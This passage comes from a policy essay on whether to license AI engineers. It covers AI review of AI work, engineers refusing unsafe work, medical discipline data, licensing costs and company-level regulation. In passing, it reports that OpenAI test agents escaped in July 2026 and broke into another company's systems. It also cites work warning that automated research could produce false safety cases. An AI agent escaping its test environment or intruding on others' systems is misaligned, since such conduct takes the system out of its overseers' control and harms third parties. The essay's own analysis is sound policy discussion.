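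Reviewers will therefore rely on AI to check AI. Chen and colleagues' agents produced more methods than people could rerun, so a separate copy of Claude read the code for each one and rejected it if it broke the rules or did not match its written description. A licensed person who signed off on the results would be vouching partly for that copy's review, and a conventional exam would not show whether she could tell when the review was wrong.

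Judgment is harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lags far behind them in choosing goals. On the 92 pairs of safety proposals, the best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people, and most of the other models did no better than chance. This is a problem for examiners because the skills that are easiest to test have clear right answers, and AI is taking over that work first. The work that remains for people depends on the kind of judgments on which the ten researchers often disagreed.

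An honest, careful licensed engineer might also approve a flawed safety case without noticing that anything is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

A board could instead test reviewers by hiding known faults in AI-written code or in the evidence for a model's safety and counting how many each candidate finds. That would be close to the actual job, and the board could use fresh examples for each generation of models. It could also give the same test to AI reviewers. If they found more of the faults than licensed engineers did, lawmakers would need some reason other than skill at finding faults to require an engineer's approval.

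## Would a license make engineers refuse unsafe work or answer for it?

Even if AI reviewers find more faults than people do, a person has something to lose by approving unsafe work. An engineer whose license is at stake might refuse an order she would otherwise follow, and if she follows it anyway, a board can punish her. This argument for licensing doesn't depend on what engineers know, because an engineer who understands that a model is dangerous may still have to choose between her conscience and her job. The argument could therefore hold even if the licensing exam were useless.

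### The replacement problem

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a team that discovers its hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool would make it perform worse. The engineers tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example combines conversations at conferences, where engineers often asked the three researchers whether to risk their jobs over such problems.

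If a company can easily replace an engineer who refuses unsafe work, she loses her job and the public gets the same product. Suppose an engineer counts losing her job as a loss of 10 points and an unsafe release as a loss of 30, because she cares a lot about the people it would hurt.

| | Her replacement would do the work | Her replacement would also refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She does the work | −30 | −30 |
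| She refuses and loses her job | −40 | −10 |

If her replacement would do the work, refusing leaves her 10 points worse off, even though she cares three times as much about safety as about her job. If her replacement would also refuse, she is 20 points better off refusing. She might even keep her job, since the company would gain nothing by firing her.

If an engineer refuses unsafe work, the employer can hire a replacement, who then faces the same choice. Conscientious engineers might therefore do unsafe work because each expects someone else to do it if they refuse. A code that bound all of them could change that expectation, so Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory license for everyone who builds medium- or high-risk AI systems. They think it would also help companies that are afraid to be the only ones to forgo unsafe work, because their competitors couldn't find engineers willing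 to do it either.

Other engineers care less about safety. If an engineer counts an unsafe release as a loss of only 5 points, she will do the work whatever her replacement would do, and only the fear of punishment could stop her. Suppose she counts losing her license as a loss of 100 points. For her to refuse, the chance of losing it would have to exceed 5 percent if her replacement would also refuse, and 10 percent if he wouldn't.

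### What it takes for every replacement to refuse

A licensing rule has to be clear enough that different engineers would refuse the same orders. A ban on falsifying safety tests is probably clear enough, but a ban on releasing unsafe models isn't while experts disagree about what is safe.

A duty to refuse unsafe work would also stop a project only if nearly every engineer obeyed it. Suppose a company can ask ten qualified people in turn, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse rises to 90 percent, but if the company can ask a hundred people, the chance that all of them refuse is only 37 percent. In practice, one refusal might encourage the next, but the company needs only a few willing people.

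Punishment has to be likely enough to worry engineers who don't care much about the rule. Finally, the company must not be able to avoid using license holders by sending the work to another country, giving it to unlicensed staff, or giving more of it to AI agents.

### Engineers and their employers

Sharma expects licensing to make it easier for engineers to refuse their employers' demands. She writes that a hospital cannot demand that a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would force the doctor to commit malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could likewise refuse a manager who wanted a model finished too quickly. In her Fordham interview, Sharma said that liability for malpractice would empower engineers to tell an employer that they cannot do something. The risk of losing a license gives engineers a reason to refuse that is harder for an employer to dispute than personal reluctance.

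Sharma also expects AI companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. Managers would then have a financial reason not to put engineers in a difficult position. An engineer who left after refusing an order would keep her license and could show it to investors if she started her own company.

The insurance could also weaken a license's effect on engineers. If the company's insurer pays for the harm, an engineer risks less by obeying an order to do unsafe work. She could still lose her license, so the effect depends heavily on whether boards revoke licenses.

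The main objection, which predates both proposals, is that engineers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them" (Mittelstadt, 2019, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*). Doctors face pressure from employers too, but they share a basic aim with their patients, and strict rules on hospitals support it. Employees of an AI company have no patient to put first, and they owe their main duty to its shareholders. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of professional and corporate codes, which found that a code had no detectable effect on unethical behavior unless it was part of the organization's culture and actively enforced.

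Mittelstadt doesn't oppose licensing. He notes that a software engineer who breaks a professional code today loses, at most, membership in a professional society. But he warns that professional ethics can draw attention to bad individuals and away from bad companies. He and Sharma therefore differ mainly over how much a license can achieve while employers' incentives stay the same.

### How often medical boards punish doctors

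State medical boards seldom use their strongest powers. Oshel and Steinbrook (2024), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practice, such as revoking, suspending or restricting a license. Boards took 0.81 such actions a year per 1,000 doctors, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. At that rate, about 3 percent of doctors would face serious discipline in a 35-year career, assuming no doctor was disciplined more than once.

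The low rate doesn't prove that boards are lax, because most doctors may never do anything that deserves serious discipline. But Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, and the board in neighboring Indiana took 0.17. Differences in conduct between the two states' doctors surely don't explain the whole gap.

In a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook also found 9,837 doctors with at least five malpractice payments in a federal database covering 1990 through 2023. Licensing boards had never acted against 75 percent of them. Some may have been competent doctors in risky specialties. The boards' inaction is harder to excuse for the 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety, 46 percent of whom had never faced board action.

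This matters because one percent of American doctors accounted for a third of paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014, according to *Doctors With Multiple Malpractice Claims, Disciplinary Actions, and Complaints* (Studdert, 2017). Doctors with bad records are also more likely than their peers to face further claims and complaints. Claims Journal's *Doctors Repeatedly Accused of Malpractice Often Quit or Start Practicing Alone* (2019) reports a later study by Studdert's team, which found that doctors were more likely to stop practicing with each extra claim, but that more than 90 percent of those with five or more paid claims kept practicing.

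Severe punishment doesn't always stop misconduct. McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues (2023), in *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*, cite a study in which about 20 percent of severely sanctioned doctors were repeat offenders. *Addressing Recidivism*, an editorial in a medical regulation journal, calls the data on repeat offending sparse, so the true figure could be quite different.

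In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) blame weak discipline on boards where busy doctors with little legal training judge their colleagues by vague standards. In five years of decisions, Tennessee's medical board often let doctors keep practicing after they had traded drugs for sex, sold forged prescriptions or committed fraud. British doctors face a tribunal that is separate from the body that sets medical standards, and it punishes serious misconduct more harshly. This supports Sharma's plan to have a separate agency enforce the rules for AI engineers.

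Disciplinary records show little about whether professionals were obeying their employers. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* sorted 6,655 offenses by physicians in the five most populous states. Negligence was the largest category at 28.7 percent, followed by a catch-all group and poor record-keeping. These categories don't show how many of the doctors were following orders.

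### Enron's auditors and California's anesthesiologists

The accountants who audited Enron are a better test of how professionals respond to pressure from the clients who pay them. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

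Carl Bass worked in an Andersen group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. He objected to some of Enron's accounting, but Andersen's Enron team overruled him. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron's business in March 2001, and other accountants with the same professional duties continued the work.

American law required licensed accountants to audit Enron, and Andersen's auditors risked losing their licenses and being sued by investors. But the accounting rules were complicated enough for the auditors to defend decisions that suited Enron, which was an important client and was paying their firm. Congress responded in 2002 mainly by changing the relationship between auditors and their clients. It stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made lead auditors rotate, and created a regulator for audit firms.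 The Enron case supports Mittelstadt's view that a professional code is weak while the employer's incentives oppose it.

License holders do sometimes refuse successfully. Sharma mentions that the medical profession forbids its members to carry out executions. In February 2006, two anesthesiologists who had agreed to attend an execution in California withdrew when they learned that they might have to intervene if the prisoner woke up or was in pain. The state then needed a licensed medical professional to inject the drug, and it postponed the execution because it could not find one in time.

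In this case, the replacements also refused. The rule was simple, most of the profession accepted it, and a court order ruled out unlicensed substitutes. Fear of a medical board was probably not the main reason they refused, since boards have rarely, if ever, disciplined a doctor for taking part in an execution. Other states have avoided the problem by using staff who are not doctors.

Two cases can't show how often license holders refuse. The record is also biased toward failures, because a company's collapse leads to hearings and trials, while an auditor who quietly persuades a client to correct its accounts leaves little evidence.

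### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Her Axios article, published on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources. Researchers and other employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

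A license might not turn these doubts into refusals. Some insiders think the problems with controlling the models are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. The malpractice standard that Sharma favors protects respectable minority views, so a company could give the work to engineers who sincerely believe the model is safe enough, and those engineers would break no rule. A license can solve the replacement problem only for conduct that nearly the whole profession condemns.

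A duty to refuse unsafe releases would also not cover the risks from models used only inside a company. Some people at the companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." To cover those risks, the duty would have to apply to training and internal use as well, and Sharma's exemption for research labs might exclude both.

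Employees can have some influence without a license. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its staff protested, and Mittelstadt takes some hope from such protests. But other contractors took up the work, and the organizers of a later walkout at Google said the company had retaliated against them. A national license could in principle bind engineers at every American company, which a protest at one company cannot do.

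### Reporting danger and refusing to take part

California's SB 53 already bars frontier AI companies from retaliating against some employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

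The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who only trains models. It protects reporting, but not talking to journalists or refusing unsafe work.

A more general California law does protect employees who refuse to do something that would break a statute or regulation. SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an engineer could probably already refuse to help write one. She would have much less protection if she refused to approve a release that was reckless but legal.

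A professional duty could cover that gap, if the board's rules said which approvals were reckless. Legislators could also close it without a license, by making the reckless act illegal or by protecting engineers who refuse. A license would add a duty to refuse and a way to punish engineers who went along, even after they changed jobs. That would help an engineer who wanted an excuse to refuse, and put pressure on one who preferred to keep quiet. But if a board punished engineers for approving dangers they knew about, some might avoid finding out, or stop putting their worries in writing.

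A medical case described by McIntosh and colleagues is a reason not to rely on a licensing board alone. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's medical board that Farid Fata, a cancer doctor, was giving patients drugs they didn't need. A year later the state wrote to her that it had found no wrongdoing. The board could have stopped Fata then, but he went on harming patients until 2013, when his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal investigators shut down the practice. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

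### Whom to blame when hundreds build a model

Hundreds of people may shape a frontier model, and none of them understands all of it. Mittelstadt points out that investigators can rarely trace a fault in such a system to one person or one action. If each person is only slightly responsible, a licensing board may be unable to fairly punish any of them.

Sharma would hold the person who gives final approval responsible for everything, from the choice of data to the safety tests, much as the engineer whose seal was on the drawings was held responsible for the Hyatt walkways. But this would make it even easier to replace an engineer who refuses, because the company would need only one willing person and could choose that person itself. The signer might also lose her license over a fault she had no realistic chance of finding.

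A law could instead require separate approvals from the people in charge of data, training, safety testing and security. Suppose the four decide independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing to approve a dangerous model. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. False alarms would also become more common. If each person refused 5 percent of safe models, about 19 percent of them would face at least one refusal.

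Requiring four signatures would help little if the company could replace any engineer who refused to sign. The law could require the company to report every refusal to its board and show the written reasons to the next engineer it asked to sign. That engineer could still approve the model, but she couldn't later claim that nobody had warned her.

Judging engineers by what they did would also be fairer than judging them by how the model turned out. Before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, somebody decided to switch off certain safeguards for the test, and a board could ask whether that decision was reasonable. It would make little sense to punish anyone for a software flaw that nobody knew about. The missed warnings are harder to judge, because several people may each have seen only part of the evidence. Such cases would be easier to decide if a rule required a named engineer to answer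 every warning in writing.

Sharma suggests that engineers keep records of their decisions, as doctors keep notes on their patients, so that investigators can find where something went wrong. But the company would hold those records, and a board with authority only over engineers might be unable to get them.

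## What licensing AI engineers would cost

A license that made some engineers more careful could still cost more than the accidents it prevented. Kleiner and Soltas made the most complete estimate of the costs and benefits of licensing across many occupations. They did not study AI engineers, and they left out harm to third parties, but their results show where the costs of a license come from.

### What the comparison between states found

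American states differ in which occupations they license. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas studied these differences using survey data on 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018. Legal definitions of occupations rarely match the ones in surveys, so they measured each state's policy on an occupation by the share of workers in that occupation who said they had a license.

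Dental assistants in Minnesota might earn more than those in Wisconsin simply because most people earn more in Minnesota. The method therefore tests whether Minnesota's dental assistants earn a lot compared with both dental assistants elsewhere and other Minnesotans.

They estimate that licensing every worker in an occupation where none were licensed raises wages by 15 percent and weekly hours per worker by 3 percent, and reduces employment by about 25 percent (29 log points). The employment estimate is the least reliable of the three. It shrinks to 8 percent, which could be due to chance, when they compare each occupation only with similar ones in the same state.

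To get a license, workers mainly give up time. Licensing added about 0.4 years to their schooling but delayed their entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years. The delay is longer because much of the required training takes place outside ordinary schools. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a license costs a worker about 11 percent of lifetime income. Higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of that loss.

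They express the overall result as a share of *occupational surplus*, meaning everything workers and customers gain because the occupation exists. Formally, it is the difference in welfare between allowing the occupation without a license and banning it. If a customer would pay up to $100 for a haircut that a barber would give for $20, the haircut creates roughly $80 of surplus, whatever the price. Licensing destroys about 12 percent of the surplus on average. Workers bear 70 percent of the loss and customers 30 percent.

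Workers lose more from licensing than their customers do, although critics usually describe it as benefiting workers at customers' expense. The workers who lose are mostly those who have to qualify. Established workers whom the law exempts get the higher wages without the training, which helps explain why they often support a new license.

Consumers lose less because they seem to value licensed work more. Kleiner and Soltas had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred it from what consumers bought. Their main calculation assumes that consumers buy about 3 percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. A 15 percent rise should then have cut the hours they bought by roughly 45 percent, but hours fell by only about 26 percent. Kleiner and Soltas conclude that consumers were willing to pay more for licensed work, and that this offset 80 percent of the higher price.

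That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about customers' sensitivity to price. If customers are half as sensitive as assumed, the same data imply an offset of only 23 percent. Across all the assumptions Kleiner and Soltas tried, the total loss ranged from 8 to 22 percent of the surplus.

### Why the 12 percent doesn't transfer to AI

The estimate covers only occupations that some states license and others don't. Among these occupations, licensing looked better in those that more states license. Extrapolating from this pattern, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that a license adds nothing to customers' willingness to pay in an occupation that no state licenses, but adds about 50 percent in one that every state licenses. An increase of 50 percent is large enough for licensing to do more good than harm.

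By that pattern, AI engineering would fall at the bad end, since no state requires a license for it. But the pattern may exist because states have gradually licensed the occupations where licensing was worthwhile. AI engineering may be unlicensed only because states have had a few years to consider frontier AI, compared with a century for dentistry.

A bigger problem is that Kleiner and Soltas's estimate omits harm to third parties. They calculate that their result would reverse if third parties valued the required training about as much as customers do. They find that implausible for barbers and similar occupations. It is much more plausible for AI engineers, because harm to third parties is the main reason to license them.

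### Does a license really shrink an occupation?

*How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) also found that licensing reduces the number of workers, by about 17 percent when comparing whole states and 27 percent when comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. The county comparison is fairer in that neighboring counties have similar economies. But it may exaggerate the national effect, because a worker who avoids a license by taking a job across the border lowers the count on one side and raises it on the other.

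*Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access to occupations* (Redbird, 2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using data on more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations over 30 years. After states passed licensing laws, typical weekly wages fell by 0.19 to 1.23 percent, which Redbird, a sociologist, treats as no effect. The number of workers rose by more than 7 percent, and the shares of women and black workers rose slightly.

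Her explanation is that an occupation without a license isn't necessarily open to everyone, because employers may hire people they know or people who look like their current staff. A license gives outsiders a published list of steps and a way to prove their competence, and new schools open to prepare them for it. If frontier AI companies hire largely through personal networks, a license could help some capable people get in.

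Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) dispute her results in *A Response to “New Closed Shop”*. Their best argument is that she counted licensing laws rather than the people who hold licenses. Many workers covered by a licensing law, such as most engineers, never need a license. If only a tenth of the workers in a covered occupation need one, a 15 percent wage premium for that tenth raises the occupation's average pay by 1.5 percent.

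They also object that Redbird left out the self-employed, combined dentists with manicurists, and had data on fewer than ten workers for a typical occupation in a given state and year. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because an average over thousands of small groups can still be precise. Kleiner also co-wrote the main study that her results contradict, though this doesn't affect his point about engineers.

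*The Impact of Occupational Licensing on Earnings and Employment* (Carollo, 2020) reaches a conclusion between those of the two sides. Carollo identified when states passed licensing laws for more than 200 occupations and followed workers for 25 years after each law. Wages grew by 4 to 7 percent more than in states without the law, and his results rule out an average fall in employment of more than 5 percent. Employment fell much further in occupations that could do little serious harm, while both pay and employment rose in those where the safety case for a license was plausible.

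The rise in employment is encouraging for supporters of an AI license. But if it happened because customers trusted licensed workers more, AI engineers might not benefit, since customers choose between models and rarely know who built them.

More recent data point to a larger effect on pay. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* reports that a 10 percent rise in licensing restrictions raised wages by 3.3 percent between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, tripling an occupation's restrictions would raise its pay by more than 40 percent relative to other occupations, so the estimate can't be a good guide to large changes.

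The cost of licensing AI engineers would depend partly on who would need a license. A law that required a few licensed engineers to approve each model would probably resemble the licensing laws for professional engineers, which have little visible effect on pay or employment. If everyone who worked on a model needed a license, the losses that Kleiner and Soltas found would be more relevant.

### The effect on prices and hiring

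AI companies' customers would barely notice if engineers' pay rose. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, puts Anthropic's staff at 4,000 and its 2026 revenue at $47 billion. If each employee cost the company $500,000 a year, a 15 percent raise for all of them would cost $300 million, or about 0.6 percent of revenue. The company spends far more on computing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Higher pay is also mostly a transfer from the company to its engineers. The real losses to society are the engineers' time and the work that doesn't get done.

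Licensing delays could cost more in AI than in most occupations because AI companies are growing so quickly. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and around 3,000 in May 2026. TrueUp's higher count of 4,000 reflects growth of 171 percent in twelve months, so at least 2,500 of those employees joined within the past year. If half of the new employees were engineers and each had to wait six months for a license, Anthropic would lose 1,000 hours of work from each engineer. At $300 an hour, the delay would cost $375 million, minus the value of whatever the engineers did while they waited.

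A law could avoid most of this by letting new engineers work under a license holder, as professional engineers' assistants do. Exempting current staff would help less than it usually does, because they could be a minority within a year or two.

### Who would stay away

Licensing especially deters people who aren't sure they will stay in an occupation. Kleiner and Soltas divided workers into four groups by how often people like them change occupations. Licensing had almost no effect on employment in the two groups that change least, but reduced it by about 40 percent (51 log points) in the group that changes most. A physicist who wants to try AI work for two years has the same reason to avoid a long qualification. An exam open to anyone would deter her, or a self-taught programmer, much less than a required degree in AI.

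Licensing also tends to keep out immigrants. Boesch, Lim and Nunn (2023), in *Occupational Licensing as a Barrier to Entry for Immigrants*, found that it reduces the employment of foreign-born workers by 18 percent relative to that of native-born workers. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, immigrants made up 34.8 percent of those in computer and mathematical occupations from 2016 to 2022, compared with 18.3 percent of those in all occupations. Nobody seems to have published the share for frontier AI companies, so the computing figure is only a rough substitute.

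By those numbers, a workforce of 5,000 engineers would include about 1,740 immigrants, and a license would keep out about 310 of them. That estimate is probably too high. Boesch and colleagues found a similar effect on immigrants who arrived as children, so foreign diplomas can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a lack of money and time may also matter, and a frontier company could pay its engineers' fees and give them time to study.

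But the company couldn't make a licensing board accept a foreign degree. In *Occupational Licensing and Skills Mismatches*, Bacon and Tani cite earlier research showing that American boards often don't recognize equivalent qualifications from abroad. They estimate that licensing makes immigrants 1.7 to 4 percent more likely to hold a job that requires less education than they have. Highly skilled AI engineers could instead work in a different country. They might be the first to leave, much as the most able immigrant physicians in Israel may have been the least likely to requalify.

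Licenses can also discourage people from moving within a country. Blair and Chung cite research by Johnson and Kleiner, who found that state licenses reduced moves between states by 36 percent, while national licenses had no such effect. The federal license that Sharma proposes would avoid this problem.

### Start-ups, foreign offices and safety teams

Large companies could easily afford a license. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a $300 million bill for the entire industry would be less than 0.25% of that amount. Smaller firms would find the fixed costs harder to bear. A licensing paperwork office that costs $2 million a year works out to $1,000 per engineer at a company with 2,000 engineers, but $100,000 at a start-up with 20.

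A company could also move reserved tasks to a foreign office, since engineers can run an American data center from almost anywhere. Legislators could make this pointless by requiring a licensed engineer to approve every model sold in the United States, wherever its engineers live. That wouldn't cover a model the company used only abroad.

The most worrying effect of licensing would be the loss of safety researchers' time. If a license took 200 hours a year, about a tenth of an engineer's working time, a safety team of 100 would lose the equivalent of 10 people. A company in a hurry might not replace those hours, because customers are more likely to notice a late product than a canceled safety experiment.

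Exempting safety researchers would prevent this, but it would also exempt some of the people whose mistakes could do the most damage. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, which is the kind of work safety teams do.

### An illustrative break-even estimate

Nobody knows how many engineers a license would cover or how much harm it would prevent. The following numbers are illustrative and are meant to show which unknown matters most.

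If 5,000 people each spend 200 hours a year on training, exams and records, and each hour is worth $300, the license costs

5,000 × 200 × $300 = $300 million a year.

The benefit of licensing is the expected yearly loss from accidents multiplied by the fraction that licensing prevents. The expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year. In that case, licensing must prevent 30 percent of the losses to pay for itself. If it prevents only 7.5 percent, about what the midwife laws achieved, expected losses must be $4 billion a year for it to break even.

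The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Yearly cost | Reduction needed if losses are $1 billion a year | Yearly losses needed if the reduction is 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $300 million | 30% | $4 billion |
| 2,500 people | $150 million | 15% | $2 billion |
| 20,000 people | $1.2 billion | Impossible (120%) | $16 billion |
| 40 hours each | $60 million | 6% | $0.8 billion |
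| 400 hours each | $600 million | 60% | $8 billion |
| $1,000 an hour | $1 billion | 100% | $13.3 billion |

An engineer's time may be worth much more than her pay. On TrueUp's figures, Anthropic brings in about $5,900 in revenue for every hour an employee works. This is a generous measure of what an hour is worth, because much of the revenue depends on computers and models the company already has. At $5,900 an hour, the license would cost $5.9 billion a year, and a 7.5 percent reduction in expected losses would be worthwhile only if those losses were above $78 billion.

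The benefit could also be smaller than the midwives' result suggests. In the earlier example of a licensing exam, the estimated reduction was slightly under 4 percent after accounting for doubts about what an exam can teach and who does the work. With that reduction and the starting values, expected losses would have to be about $8 billion a year for licensing to break even.

Expected accident losses have by far the widest range. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 in 100,000, expected losses are $10 million a year, and the license would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every accident. If the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 1 in 100, expected losses are $100 billion a year, and the license would pay for itself by preventing 0.3 percent of them. The second estimate is 10,000 times the first, while the cost in the table's most expensive row is only 20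 times the cost in the cheapest.

A license could increase the risk of a disaster by taking hours from safety research or by making engineers follow outdated tests, so even people who fear a disaster might have reason to oppose one. If expected losses were $100 billion, a license that increased the risk by 1 percent would add $1 billion to them, more than three times what it cost in engineers' time. The more dangerous AI is, the more the case for a license depends on whether it makes accidents less likely at all, rather than on its cost.

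### Is slower development a cost?

The estimate treats lost engineering time as a cost, but some people would count it as a benefit. If AI companies are building models faster than anyone can learn to control them, a delay gives safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare.

The value of a delay depends on the same uncertain risks. Suppose a month's delay costs the public $10 billion because medicines and other useful things arrive later. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. No one can measure such a small change in risk, so people will probably judge the delay by how dangerous they already think AI is.

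Licensing would probably cause only a short delay. If engineers lost a tenth of their time, a model that normally takes 12 months to build would take at most about 13. The delay would be shorter if the company were waiting for computing power rather than for its staff.

A delay also helps only if it slows safety research less than the rest of the work. A license that took a tenth of everyone's time would slow both equally, so safety researchers would have an extra month before the model was ready but would get no more done. Training in useful safety methods could help them do more, but that benefit would come from the training, not the delay.

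Competition weakens the argument for a license that covers only some companies. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing to mean that the company would slow its development only if the whole industry did. A national license would apply to all of Anthropic's American competitors, but companies abroad could use the delay to catch up. If they were less careful, the delay might increase the risk.

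Licensing engineers could even speed up the automation of AI research, the kind of development that worries people most. Engineers would become scarcer and more expensive, while AI agents would need no license, so companies would have another reason to let agents do the research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan already centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. To slow this automation, a law would have to limit what companies let the agents do, not just who may supervise them.

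## Licensing people compared with regulating companies

Most proposals for governing frontier AI apply to companies, because companies make the most important decisions. An engineer can refuse to train a model, but she can't buy the computing power for one, set its release date or decide how much to spend on testing it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing the companies that build them. Congress enacted neither proposal.

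### Why regulate the company?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in detail for regulating companies. It mainly criticizes laws that apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more time to think, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model still beat many frontier models at math and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

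Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company may let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It may have one model that can act on its own for days and another that can explain how to make a biological weapon, and the two may be much more dangerous together. Only a regulator that supervises the whole company would be likely to notice such dangers.

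This is also an argument against relying on engineers' licenses, since the engineers who trained each model could have done their work well without knowing about the other. But Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss which companies a law should cover and leave open what it should require of them. They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and they estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A law could require those firms to employ licensed people in certain jobs.

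### Private certificates and drug-style approval

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary certificate for companies. The government would authorize several private bodies to inspect frontier companies and certify those that met a high standard of care. In return, certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants the private bodies to compete.

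They could compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball says his plan includes safeguards against this kind of competition. The certificate's protection from lawsuits also wouldn't cover every risk. When OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, no customer had misused anything, so the certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit.

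Hinton's plan would be compulsory. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers the October 2026 interview that Shibu reported. In it, Hinton said that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much scrutiny. He guessed that the situation would become much worse within a year or two, but he was not asking for AI to stop. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account from 虎嗅网, explains that he wants companies to submit evidence of safety to independent evaluators instead of judging their own products.

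Requiring approval before release would put the burden of proof on the company, which neither an engineer's license nor a voluntary certificate does. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think drugs are a poor comparison. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but an AI model can suddenly do so if the company changes the software around it or somebody finds a way past its safeguards. They prefer the comparison with banks, which regulators supervise continuously. Approval before release would also miss a model that a company used only internally, unless the law covered internal use too.

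Ball made a broader objection in a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, published by the podcaster Shapira. He said that an FDA for AI would have many side effects and hold back a lot of good. He also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. He may be right about such an extreme case, but companies and their critics are more likely to disagree about models whose danger is uncertain.

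### What the law requires now

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI companies, and the federal government has a voluntary framework.

| | In force | Main duties of large companies | Outside check | License for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | No audit required | None |
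| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement every two years | No audit required | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar to New York, with a disclosure statement every year | Annual independent audit | None |
| Federal framework | August 2026 | Give the government previews of powerful models before release | Government review | None known |

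The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up that spent $5 billion on training before it had anything to sell would be exempt from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a company.

None of the three states has to approve a model before a company releases it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a company may publish its report when it releases the model. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, a danger that Sharma's proposed license might miss.

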